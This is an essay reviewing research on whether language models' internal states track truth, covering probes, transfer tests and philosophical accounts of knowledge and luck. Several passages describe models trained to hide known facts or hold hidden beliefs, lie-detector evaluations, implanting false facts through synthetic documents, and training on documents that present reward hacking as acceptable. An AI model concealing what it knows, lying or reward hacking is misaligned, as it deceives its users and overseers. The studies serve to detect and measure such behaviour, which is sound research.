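Suppose a researcher fits a probe to English statements about geography and it does badly on Spanish ones. The activations may not separate true from false in Spanish, or they may do so along a different direction, which the probe misses. Testing a probe on a kind of statement it wasn't fitted to, called a transfer test, can't distinguish these possibilities. The researcher can instead fit a new probe to Spanish statements and test it on other Spanish statements. If that probe also does badly, the information is probably missing from those activations, or at least hard to read from them. If it does well, the information is there, but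 the two probes may be reading different states, so the result doesn't show that one state is reliable in both languages.

The model's stated answer may also depend on how we get it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. Writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model finish it worked best across their settings, and often revealed the secret. When we report how reliable a model's stated answers are, we therefore have to specify how we got them.

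Most of the experiments below measure AUROC, which differs from reliability because reliability also depends on the fraction of statements that are true. Suppose a probe marks 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones as true. If half the statements are true, 90% of those it marks as true are true. If only one statement in ten is true, then for every hundred statements it marks nine true ones and nine false ones as true, so its reliability is 50%, even though it separates true from false statements equally well.

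### Negation and unfamiliar wording

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe and Burns and colleagues' unlabelled search on LLaMA 30b, and found that both failed to generalize "in very basic ways". According to *Truth is Universal*, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes fitted to plain statements failed on statements containing "not". The same paper reports a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple true and false statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies, so the earlier failures don't prove that no probe can generalize better.

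Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether the fault lay in the probes or in the states. They rewrote true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, negations or the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*, or machine-translated them into French and Spanish. For each of ten models from four families, they fitted new probes to each rewritten version and tested them on held-out statements in the same style. They also measured each model's stated answers, rather than its internal states, by showing it six worked examples, asking whether a statement was correct, and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two replies.

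Negation had no effect on the AUROC of the new probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The information was still in the activations, so Haller and colleagues attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the probe. The model's own judgment of negated statements got noticeably worse, so negation affected the internal state less than the model's answers.

Other rewordings damaged the states. Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

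PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

A text has low perplexity when the model predicts it well. For OLMo, whose training text is public, statements had lower perplexity when their phrases were more common in that text (correlation −0.69), so perplexity is a rough stand-in for distance from the training distribution. For Llama 8B, both kinds of probe and the stated judgments had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, and all of these scores fell as perplexity rose.

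The size of the fall varied a lot. The table shows the slope of AUROC against perplexity for some of the models, with a small neural network as the probe. The simple statements are from Azaria and Mitchell's set, and the exam questions are from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and university subjects.

| Model | Simple statements | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
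| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1. The slopes are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much a given rise in perplexity degrades truth representations. Haller and colleagues conclude that these representations degrade in every model they tested. The Gemma results fit that conclusion poorly, since none of the smaller Gemma model's slopes on the four sets of statements is larger than its margin of error. The largest Llama model had the steepest decline, so greater scale didn't prevent the problem here.

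Distance from the training text doesn't fully explain the losses. Translation barely changed perplexity but caused larger losses than rewordings that changed it a lot. Among exam subjects, sociology and marketing had small losses, while world history started high and fell steeply, and more familiar subjects weren't reliably more robust. Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly didn't help either. The slope for those was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee an internal state that stays reliable under rewording.

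Some of the loss may come from the experiment itself. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe using the original wording and kept it for the rewritten versions, though a different layer may work best for Spanish. A heavily garbled sentence may also no longer express anything clearly true or false. Even so, the results are evidence against treating a score on neatly worded English statements as a measure of the model's reliability on the subject.

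### Other tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model's activations show that its own answer is wrong. They had four models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, give free-form answers on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences that test for gender bias. Then they trained probes to predict which answers were correct.

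The signal was strongest at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral's trivia answers, a probe at the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the reply. The best score based only on the probabilities of the model's words, also taken at the exact answer, was 0.75. On mathematics, the probe reached 0.92.

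They then tested each probe on the other tasks. Most scores were above 0.5, but using the probabilities of the model's words usually worked as well. The probes did better mainly when the tasks needed similar skills. For example, probes carried over from one set of factual questions to another, and from one test of common sense to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

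If anything, their test favoured the probes. They counted a probe that was consistently backwards on the new task as a success, by replacing its AUROC with one minus the AUROC whenever that was higher. Knowing to flip such a probe requires labels, which someone relying on it for unlabelled answers wouldn't have. They also chose the layer and text position using the task on which they tested the probe. The probes still added little, so the evidence against one reading that works across all tasks is fairly strong.

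Within a task, the internal state could be a much more reliable guide to the right answer than the model's own answer. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model for each question and had a probe choose one. Among questions where the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe's choices were sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate. The gain was small where the model was already mostly right. It also depends on which questions are counted. Gekhman and colleagues used a similar method on all their questions and gained only about 2.5 points on average.

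More recent tests exclude whole kinds of deception from the probe's training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes training a separate lie-detecting probe for each of four models and then scoring it on kinds of lie it was not trained on. The available data cover three such kinds for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma, so a claim that a probe detects "lying in general" would mean something different for each model.

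### Models that go wrong on cue

The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues separate the state, the probe and the answer more cleanly than any of these tests. They tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, giving 96 models that err only when Bob's name appears, and then according to a rule. When answering for Bob, a model asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another bases its answer on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", and a model asked whether a city is its region's capital answers yes if the city is the region's largest.

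The 75% recovery mentioned earlier comes from the hardest version of the test, which went from easy questions under Alice's name to hard ones under Bob's. For arithmetic, "hard" meant larger numbers. They measured the share of lost performance that a probe recovers:

recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is an AUROC of 0.87, for a probe fitted to correct answers under Alice's name. The floor is an AUROC of 0.53, for a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers under his own name. The best transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.79.

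Mallen and colleagues also fitted a probe directly to the correct answers on prompts with Bob's name, and it recovered 98% of the gap. The activations therefore contained almost as much information about the truth when the model was giving Bob's answers as when it was giving Alice's. The transferred probe lost about a quarter of the gap when the model's answers followed Bob's rules, and most of that loss came from the probe rather than from missing information in the activations.

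When a prompt names Alice, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe trained on those prompts may learn to read either one. On prompts naming Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, but some in later layers followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at any other layer, which they can do without correct answers for Bob.

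Recovery varied widely between classes. The method that recovered 75% overall recovered 92% for the sentiment of reviews but 40% for science questions. Wording also mattered, at least for Mistral 7B, where phrasing each question in one of ten or more ways lowered the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%. Most of the loss came from the methods that use no labels, and recovery by the search method of Burns and colleagues fell from 67% to about zero. Putting the varied text inside one fixed question format brought the average back to 61%.

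Mallen and colleagues caution that their tuning may have overwritten some of a model's natural circuits, and that the new behaviors didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They also didn't test the SmartVault's worst case, a model that always uses a mechanism that fails to track the truth but happens to agree with it on every question people can check. Training a probe on such questions would not steer it away from that mechanism.

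More recent work gives less reason for optimism. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One detector was a judge that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Another used the probabilities of the model's words, and two were activation probes. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

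Cooney then tried 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, after checking in the chain of thought that they held them. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney says the judge's score is partly an artefact, since the checking favoured beliefs that show up in the written reasoning, and concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. These results are compatible with the finding that a state can stay right while the answer goes wrong, because a poor detector may miss the state. But they make it risky to assume that success rates on quirky models, or on models that lie when told to, will carry over to models that hide their beliefs.

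The preprint *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive, after a causal test meant to rule out coincidental correlations. Reliability is how often the method is right when it claims to have found knowledge. The 78.3% figure doesn't measure this, since a method could score 100% by claiming to find knowledge in every case.

### What reliability claims are justified?

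The evidence best supports the reliability of internal states on plain factual statements in familiar wording. In several mid-sized open models, a probe fitted to similar labelled statements can use these states to separate true from false well. At least in Llama 8B, this extends to negated statements if the probe was fitted to those too. The evidence doesn't show that a state is reliable on a subject "however the question is put", because translation makes it less reliable, though the Gemma results suggest that some models come closer to this than others.

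Claims about a model's own errors should specify the task. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers to trivia questions can reasonably use a probe fitted to other trivia questions, but shouldn't expect it to work on mathematics without testing it there. In models that give wrong answers on a known cue, the internal state usually stays right, though these models had just learned the right answers in training.

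No one has measured a success rate for a capable model that hides what it has worked out, on questions that nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues' 75% comes closest to those conditions, but their "hard" questions still have known answers, and they chose the cue that makes the model err. To apply that figure to a real case, we would need some reason to think that the same mechanism produces the state there. A high score on the questions we can check isn't such a reason, since the human simulator would get a high score too.

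## How can sensitivity and safety be tested in a language model?

Sensitivity and safety concern cases that didn't occur, so they can't be read off a success rate, which counts only the cases that did. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) describes sensitivity in terms of the closest worlds where a belief is false, and safety in terms of the closest worlds where the agent holds it. Philosophers have to imagine these worlds, but researchers can build some of them for a language model by running it on a different input or training it on different text. They first have to decide what "if the fact were otherwise" means for a model that has encountered the fact only in text.

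### Three ways for a fact to be otherwise

A network's activations depend only on its weights and its input, so a fact can affect an internal state only through the input or through the text and feedback that shaped the weights. If the fact changes after training and the input contains no information about the change, the change can't affect the state. So we could vary three things.

The easiest thing to change is the input. This tests sensitivity directly when changing the input also changes the fact. In a simulated SmartVault, a researcher could run the same evening twice, with and without a plan to tape a photograph over the lens, and check that the state indicating a covered lens switches on only when the plan includes the photograph. If it does, the state tracks whether the lens is covered, at least for the kinds of tampering she simulated. Replacing "Ottawa" with "Toronto" in "Ottawa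 is the capital of Canada" changes the statement but not the capital. A state that switches off for "Toronto" has passed a test on a neighbouring question, which is relevant to safety, but we still don't know what it would have done if Canada had chosen Toronto as its capital.

Changing the training text is a closer test of sensitivity. We could train one copy of a model on text that gives Ottawa as Canada's capital and another on text that gives Toronto, then compare their internal states. If the states differ accordingly, they follow the text. To conclude that they also follow the fact, we need to know that the text would have been different if the fact had been. This is practically certain for capital cities, because journalists, officials and mapmakers would all have written "Toronto" if it were the capital. It is false for popular myths. Many people write that Vikings wore horned helmets,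 and they would probably have written it whatever Vikings wore. Unless a model can work out the truth from other things its sources got right, its state is at most as sensitive to a fact as those sources are. The same training can therefore produce states that are sensitive to the facts about capitals but not about helmets, and a probe may read both equally well.

The third option is to wait for the world to change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model whose training text stopped in 2018 would have been right about the capital's name, then wrong, then right again, with the same activations throughout. To pass this test, a model needs a source of news, such as a search tool.

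Which of these tests matches Nozick's condition depends on the fact. If a country could easily have changed its prime minister last month, the closest world where our statement about the prime minister is false may be one where that change happened. A model that had not received the news would still have the same internal state in that world. If the statement is about who won an election in 1960, sixty years of later text would also be different in the closest world where it is false. A claim that a state is sensitive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the fact would have changed.

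### Rewording the question

Many experiments keep the fact the same and change only the wording, which is closer to a test of adherence. An early example, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), tested BERT and similar models on 328 sentence patterns, written or collected for 38 kinds of fact. For instance, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should get the same answer. To make the task easier, the models could choose only among plausible answers, such as the names of television networks.

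The large version of BERT was right about 48.1% of facts with the original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. Requiring only one correct answer, rather than all of them, could therefore more than double the share of facts we say it knew. It gave the same answer to two wordings of the same question 61.1% of the time.

Requiring a correct answer on every wording of a question is sometimes a good way to remove lucky guesses. Suppose an internal state tracks 600 of 1,000 yes/no facts and is right at chance on the other 400. We expect it to be right on 800 facts, and 200 of these, or 25%, are luck. Now suppose we ask each question in five wordings and keep only the facts that the state gets right in all five. The 600 facts it tracks remain. If the guesses are independent, a guessed fact survives with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. That leaves about 12.5 lucky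 facts out of 612.5, or 2%.

But the state's guesses may be correlated across rewordings. For example, it might indicate "true" whenever a statement mentions a famous city. The rewordings all mention the same cities, so the state would indicate the same value all five times, and all 200 lucky facts would pass.

| Wordings that must all be right | Lucky facts left, independent guesses | Share of facts kept | Lucky facts left, fixed shortcut | Share of facts kept |
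| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 25% | 200 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 14% | 200 | 25% |
| 3 | 50 | 8% | 200 | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 2% | 200 | 25% |

If half of the guessed facts come from the shortcut and half from independent guesses, about 106 lucky guesses remain after five wordings, or 15% of the facts kept. The tester doesn't know these shares, only that 800 facts passed with one wording and how many still pass with five. Her count would fall to about 612 if all the guesses were independent but stay at 800 if they all came from the shortcut, so the model would look more trustworthy when more of the facts that passed were lucky guesses.

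A state is stable if it gives the same verdict in nearby cases, and safe if its verdicts in those cases are correct. To show how much the two can differ, Elazar and colleagues included a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. The rule was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate, and every answer it got right by luck was right in all the wordings. Three of their seven models answered fewer facts correctly across all wordings than this rule did.

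To catch a shortcut, we have to test statements where the correct answer changes too. We could pair "Rome is the capital of Italy" with "Milan is the capital of Italy". A state that switches on for any famous city would get one of them wrong, so none of the 200 lucky facts would pass if we required both answers to be right. We have to choose the neighbouring statement carefully, because a state that favours the more famous of two cities would pass on Italy but fail on Australia, where Sydney is more famous than Canberra.

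Negating a question also changes its correct answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their analysis suggests that models handle "not" by suppressing the original answer, and that they repeat it when the suppression is too weak. A model that answers "Madrid" to both the original and the negated question could pass any number of paraphrase tests, though its internal state about Spain may still be accurate.

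### Stability among other beliefs

Besides rewording a claim, we can disturb a model's state without changing the fact by having it suppose other statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* starts from a principle in formal epistemology that a stable belief should remain probable when we suppose any other statement the believer doesn't reject. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

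A probe first sorts statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented places or drugs. Statements it sorts as true count as beliefs, and any statement *x* that it doesn't sort as false counts as unrejected. The stability of a belief P is then

γ(P) = (unrejected statements *x* for which Pr(P | *x*) > t) / (all unrejected statements *x* other than P)

Here *t* is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gives to any belief in that subject. To estimate Pr(P | *x*), the experimenters feed the model the sentence "Given *x*, P" and apply a probe to its activations.

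They did this for 12 models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions. Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so stability adds information beyond probability. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because the 95% interval excluded zero in only 12 combinations, 11 in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

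High stability doesn't make a belief sensitive, because the calculation never supposes that P is false. It doesn't make a belief safe either. The paper points out that a wrong judgment that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable without being reliable. The statements *x* also come from the same collection and count equally, so many of them are probably irrelevant to P. For example, the location of Surat has no bearing on the location of Paris, so a state that doesn't change in response to it has passed a fairly easy test.

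Low stability can also mislead. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), which scores a model's answer by its consistency with neighbouring beliefs, warns that favouring high scores may marginalize specialized knowledge, because models often treat obscure facts as isolated. For example, a model could be right about an obscure village because its training data included one accurate gazetteer, yet have few other beliefs that support its answer.

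### Implanting false facts

For the second kind of test, researchers need a model that has read different text. Training a large model from scratch to change one fact would be absurdly expensive, so they take a finished model and continue training it on invented documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims this way, in four classes:

- Events after the model's training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
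- Conceivable but false events from before then, such as a golfer rejecting a move that he in fact made.
- Technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane.
- Obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. For comparison, they tried persuasive instructions in the prompt and a technique that edits single associations in the weights.

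Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would apply false claims in tasks that did not ask about them directly. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Across their claims, both training on documents and prompting made models apply the false fact in tasks like these, though less often for obvious falsehoods, while editing the weights mostly failed. They then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on the documents mostly kept it, except for some of the obvious falsehoods. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false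 when asked to criticize a text.

The internal states changed as well. A probe fitted to ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and tested each probe on a topic it wasn't fitted to. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it. Slocum and colleagues caution that detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

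These results support half of what sensitivity requires, that the state would have been different if the text had been. But they count against safety, because the text changed while cakes and concrete stayed the same, and the state came to indicate a falsehood. How much this matters depends on how easily such text could have been in the training data, which is very unlikely for cake temperatures but not for a war in which both sides pay people to write. Most implanted claims took hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but the researchers concentrated these at the end of training, so the same number scattered through ordinary training text might have much less effect.

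People protect themselves from false testimony partly by considering who is speaking. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to make the people and institutions in them look more or less credible, the model's belief changed little. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but also made the documents more generic. Conflict with what the model had already learned protected it better. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply the model would come to believe it (r² near 0.6 on most measures). So a state about gravity, which a huge body of consistent text supports, is probably safer from bad sources than one about a golfer's career.

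Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to believe whatever appeared inside a special tag in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document's fact placed before it in the tag, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Belief was weaker when a user pushed back and when the fact concerned an event after the model's cutoff, which the model tended to attribute to the instructions. They also measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers when the tag contained a falsehood. These words surfaced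 in the original model but mostly didn't in the trained one.

This model would do very well on a naive version of the input test, because when we change the tag, its answers and apparently its internal states change to match. But the state follows the tag, so it is sensitive to the fact only if whoever fills in the tag is. Similarly, though less visibly, a model trained on a lot of text is sensitive to a fact only if the people who wrote the text were.

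Implanted beliefs can also look deeper than they are. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing it, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. After this training, the model described reward hacking favourably under direct questioning, in related tasks and in debate. Jose and Stastny then rewarded it for hacking in coding exercises. Earlier work had found that rewarding hacking can make models misbehave more widely, and that a short instruction during the exercises calling reward hacking acceptable prevents this. The documents should have had the same effect if they had given the model the same belief, but models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that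 had learned to hack without them.

Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning when they created a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. Their implanted belief was about what is acceptable, not a matter of fact, so the result may not carry over to cake temperatures. It still shows that a model can answer every question as if it held a belief and then learn from new experience as if it didn't. Training on such documents also differs in other ways from having had different text from the start. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites earlier findings that the method leaves easily detectable traces in a model's representations and damages some of its abilities.

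### When the world changes after training

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes between inherited and live connections from a model's output to the facts. A model inherits a connection if the people who wrote its training text corrected their mistakes against the facts, and the effects of those corrections survived training. It has a live connection if a new mismatch with the facts can change what it produces now.

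To inherit sensitivity to the facts, a model needs more than text on the right subject. A model trained mostly on propaganda also inherits its writers' practice, but propagandists correct their work according to how the audience reacts or what the party wants. Their account of a battle would read the same whoever had won.

After training, new events can't affect an isolated model's states. The model with the 2018 cutoff can't detect that Kazakhstan has since renamed its capital, however well it tracked capitals before then. We could avoid this problem by dating the statement, since it will always be true that the city was called Astana in June 2018. A probe on an isolated model should then get credit for the dated statement. We would have to test separately whether the model itself distinguishes "is" from "was in 2018".

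A search tool or a sensor can supply the missing path, but that isn't enough to correct errors. In Reynolds's account, the change must reach the system, the system must be able to register the mismatch, the check must not repeat the original error, the mismatch must be specific enough to guide a revision, and the revision must happen in time. He imagines a thermometer whose monitor correctly reports drift, but everybody ignores the alerts, so nothing gets corrected.

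Reynolds calls the pattern of such connections a truth-tracking profile. It helps predict which kinds of task a system will get right, whereas Nozick's tracking condition concerns a particular belief. The two are closest in an experiment he proposes that compares a system that has a frozen copy of a record with one that can consult the live source. The source changes in half the trials. A sensitive system should change its answer only when it has the live source and the source has changed. In another proposed experiment, a medical system answers some questions that depend on published guidelines and others that depend on a patient's current measurements. Looking up records should help mainly with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second.

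He reports no results from real models, so for now the profile is a plan for experiments. If a system passed the experiment with the live source, its success would be due to the model and the source together. The model's own state would depend on the page the search tool had put into its input, so it would be only as sensitive as that page. A page not updated since 2018 would bring back the old error.

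### Mathematics

None of this transfers directly to mathematics, where sensitivity is trivial and safety depends on neighbouring questions. If a state indicates that 12 + 25 is 37, we can test whether it is also right about 13 + 25 and 12 + 26, and whether it rejects 38 as the answer to 12 + 25. A pass shows that the state comes from something that gives right answers over that range, which a memorized sum would not, but it is little evidence about long multiplication.

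Changing the training text still makes sense, because people can write false things about sums. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others they came from a single false rule that Krestnikov applied to every problem of the same type. He then measured the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution:

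share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making procedure could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 0.5.

Against random errors, the correct solution scored 59.0% in the largest model in the main comparison, which had 86 million parameters. Smaller models showed no preference for it. Against the consistent false rule, which made the wrong text as regular as the right text, no model preferred the truth, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The largest model did favour the correct solution, at 55.6%, over a different false rule that altered only the first multiplication. These are tiny models, and real text contains far more correct arithmetic than systematically wrong arithmetic. But the fact that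 mathematical truths are necessary evidently did little to protect these models from consistent falsehood.

Krestnikov also shows that a common scoring method exaggerates a model's preference for correct solutions. The 86-million-parameter model prefers the correct solution 87.4% of the time when we compare it with only the one wrong solution in the training text. But a random error can take about a dozen forms, so the model divides its probability for wrong solutions among them and gives each one little. Gekhman and colleagues' K also compares correct and incorrect answers in pairs, so it could be inflated in the same way when it ranks answers by the model's probability of producing them.

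Mathematical truths don't go out of date, so a model doesn't need updates about them, but it can use a check that doesn't come from its training text. Reynolds notes that proofs and formal checking can correct errors without contact with the physical world, and that developers already train models on rewards from proof checkers and program tests. A consistent false rule would then fail the check whenever it gave a wrong result, however often it appeared in the training text. This protection covers only what the checker can verify, and only the errors it catches during training.

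## Does a state that is right by luck, or only under narrow conditions, count?

A state can be right in every case we test and still be right only by luck. It can also be right for a good reason, but only when we ask in a particular way. Before deciding whether either counts as knowledge, we need to set aside the harmless kinds of luck.

### Lucky evidence and lucky truth

Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, calls an event lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in close possible worlds with relevantly similar starting conditions. A lottery win is lucky in this sense, unlike this morning's sunrise. Luck comes in degrees. You are luckier if a sniper's bullet misses you by inches than by a few feet, and beyond some distance the miss is no longer lucky.

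He uses this to distinguish veritic luck from harmless luck in coming across the evidence. Suppose someone passes a door at the one moment when she can overhear a conversation. She was lucky to be there, but she heard it clearly, so it is no accident that her belief about it is true, and she has knowledge. In a case of veritic luck, a man sees a sheep-shaped object in a field and believes there is a sheep there. There is one, hidden behind the object, so his belief is true only by luck, like Smith's about the ten coins, and he doesn't have knowledge.

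According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Peter Unger listed other kinds of luck that don't prevent knowledge in 1968. The known fact can itself be an accident, as when a witness sees a car crash. The knower can also exist by accident, or still have the abilities she needs by accident, as when a bullet narrowly misses the parts of her brain that she thinks with.

Much of a language model's evidence reaches it by luck. A web crawler might save the only page about a small village a week before the site closes. If the page comes from a careful source, the model is lucky to have trained on it but isn't lucky to be right about the village. If the page is a forum post by someone who guessed correctly, the model is lucky to be right, because training on that sort of post would usually produce a false belief.

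Luck about evidence is a contested case in between. Hamid Vahid argued that it destroys knowledge when the person could easily have been unjustified in her belief, as with the reader who missed the false denial of the dictator's death. The model's counterpart would be a state that is right about the death only because a filter happened to remove thousands of pages repeating the denial. Vahid's condition explains why we might hesitate to call that state knowledge, but it also excludes clear cases of knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, a bank teller happens to look up just as a robber's mask slips and sees that he is the bank's president. She obviously knows who robbed the bank, even though she could easily have been looking down at her cash drawer.

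### Four ways to be right by luck

The simplest case is a guess. In the encyclopedia's example, Dylan believes that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts because he is fond of that card, and he happens to be right. A trained network always responds to a given input in the same way, so the chance comes from training. Training starts from random numbers, which can leave a model with a slight preference among answers that its training text did not settle. For example, a model might lean towards Lyon as the birthplace of an obscure painter who was in fact born there, although another training run might have made it lean towards Bordeaux.

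Guesses between "true" and "false" show that luck must be defined carefully. In 2003, Pritchard defined a true belief as veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Dylan's belief is lucky by this definition because he would be wrong 31 times in 32. A state that guesses whether a statement is true would be wrong only about half the time, so it wouldn't count as lucky. Pritchard's safety condition works better for probes because a guess made by coin toss fails it.

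The second case is a shortcut. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may assume that anyone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. The shortcut is more reliable than a blind guess, because it is right about most such people. But it would have given the same answer if Lindgren's parents had moved to Denmark before her birth. The same shortcut would give England as Freddie Mercury's birthplace, though he was born in Zanzibar.

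In the third case, a model gives the right answer because two errors cancel, much as a secret swap of prisoners corrected the error of Zagzebski's judge. Asked which country *Pippi Longstocking*'s author was born in, the model identifies the author as Hans Christian Andersen, then wrongly places Andersen's birth in Sweden.

The last case comes from Bertrand Russell, who described a man looking at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. A comparable state in a model indicates "true" for every statement, so it is right whenever the statement is true. Its reliability is the share of true statements in the test, which is 50% on a balanced set and 90% on a set where nine in ten statements are true. It also has perfect adherence, since it never stops indicating "true".

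As with the famous-city shortcut, rewording the question catches few of these, and neighbouring questions with different answers catch most of them:

| Why the state is right | Still right after rewording? | Right on neighbouring questions with other answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It comes from an accurate page that the crawler nearly missed | Usually | Yes, on whatever the source covers |
| Chance guess | Often not | Only by chance |
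| Shortcut from name to country | Yes | Until a name misleads |
| Two errors that cancel | Possibly | Mostly not |
| It always indicates "true" | Yes | No, it is wrong about every false statement |

### Can we see the difference inside a model?

Saynova and colleagues looked for these differences in GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They began with 1,209 completions that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, because its answers were correct. They judged that 510 of these probably relied on a shortcut, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized. So this widely used set of "known" facts seems to include many that the model may not have recalled.

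They then built cleaner sets of guesses, shortcuts and recalled facts. They counted a completion as a guess if it had the right form (a place, say, when the prompt called for one) but wasn't among the model's top three choices in at least five wordings of the prompt. For shortcuts, they invented people whose names the model couldn't have seen and kept the answers it gave consistently. For recall, they kept correct and consistent answers about popular subjects where their filters found no shortcut. One filter looked for prompts that favour an answer regardless of the subject, as when a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "born in" and "London" often occur together.

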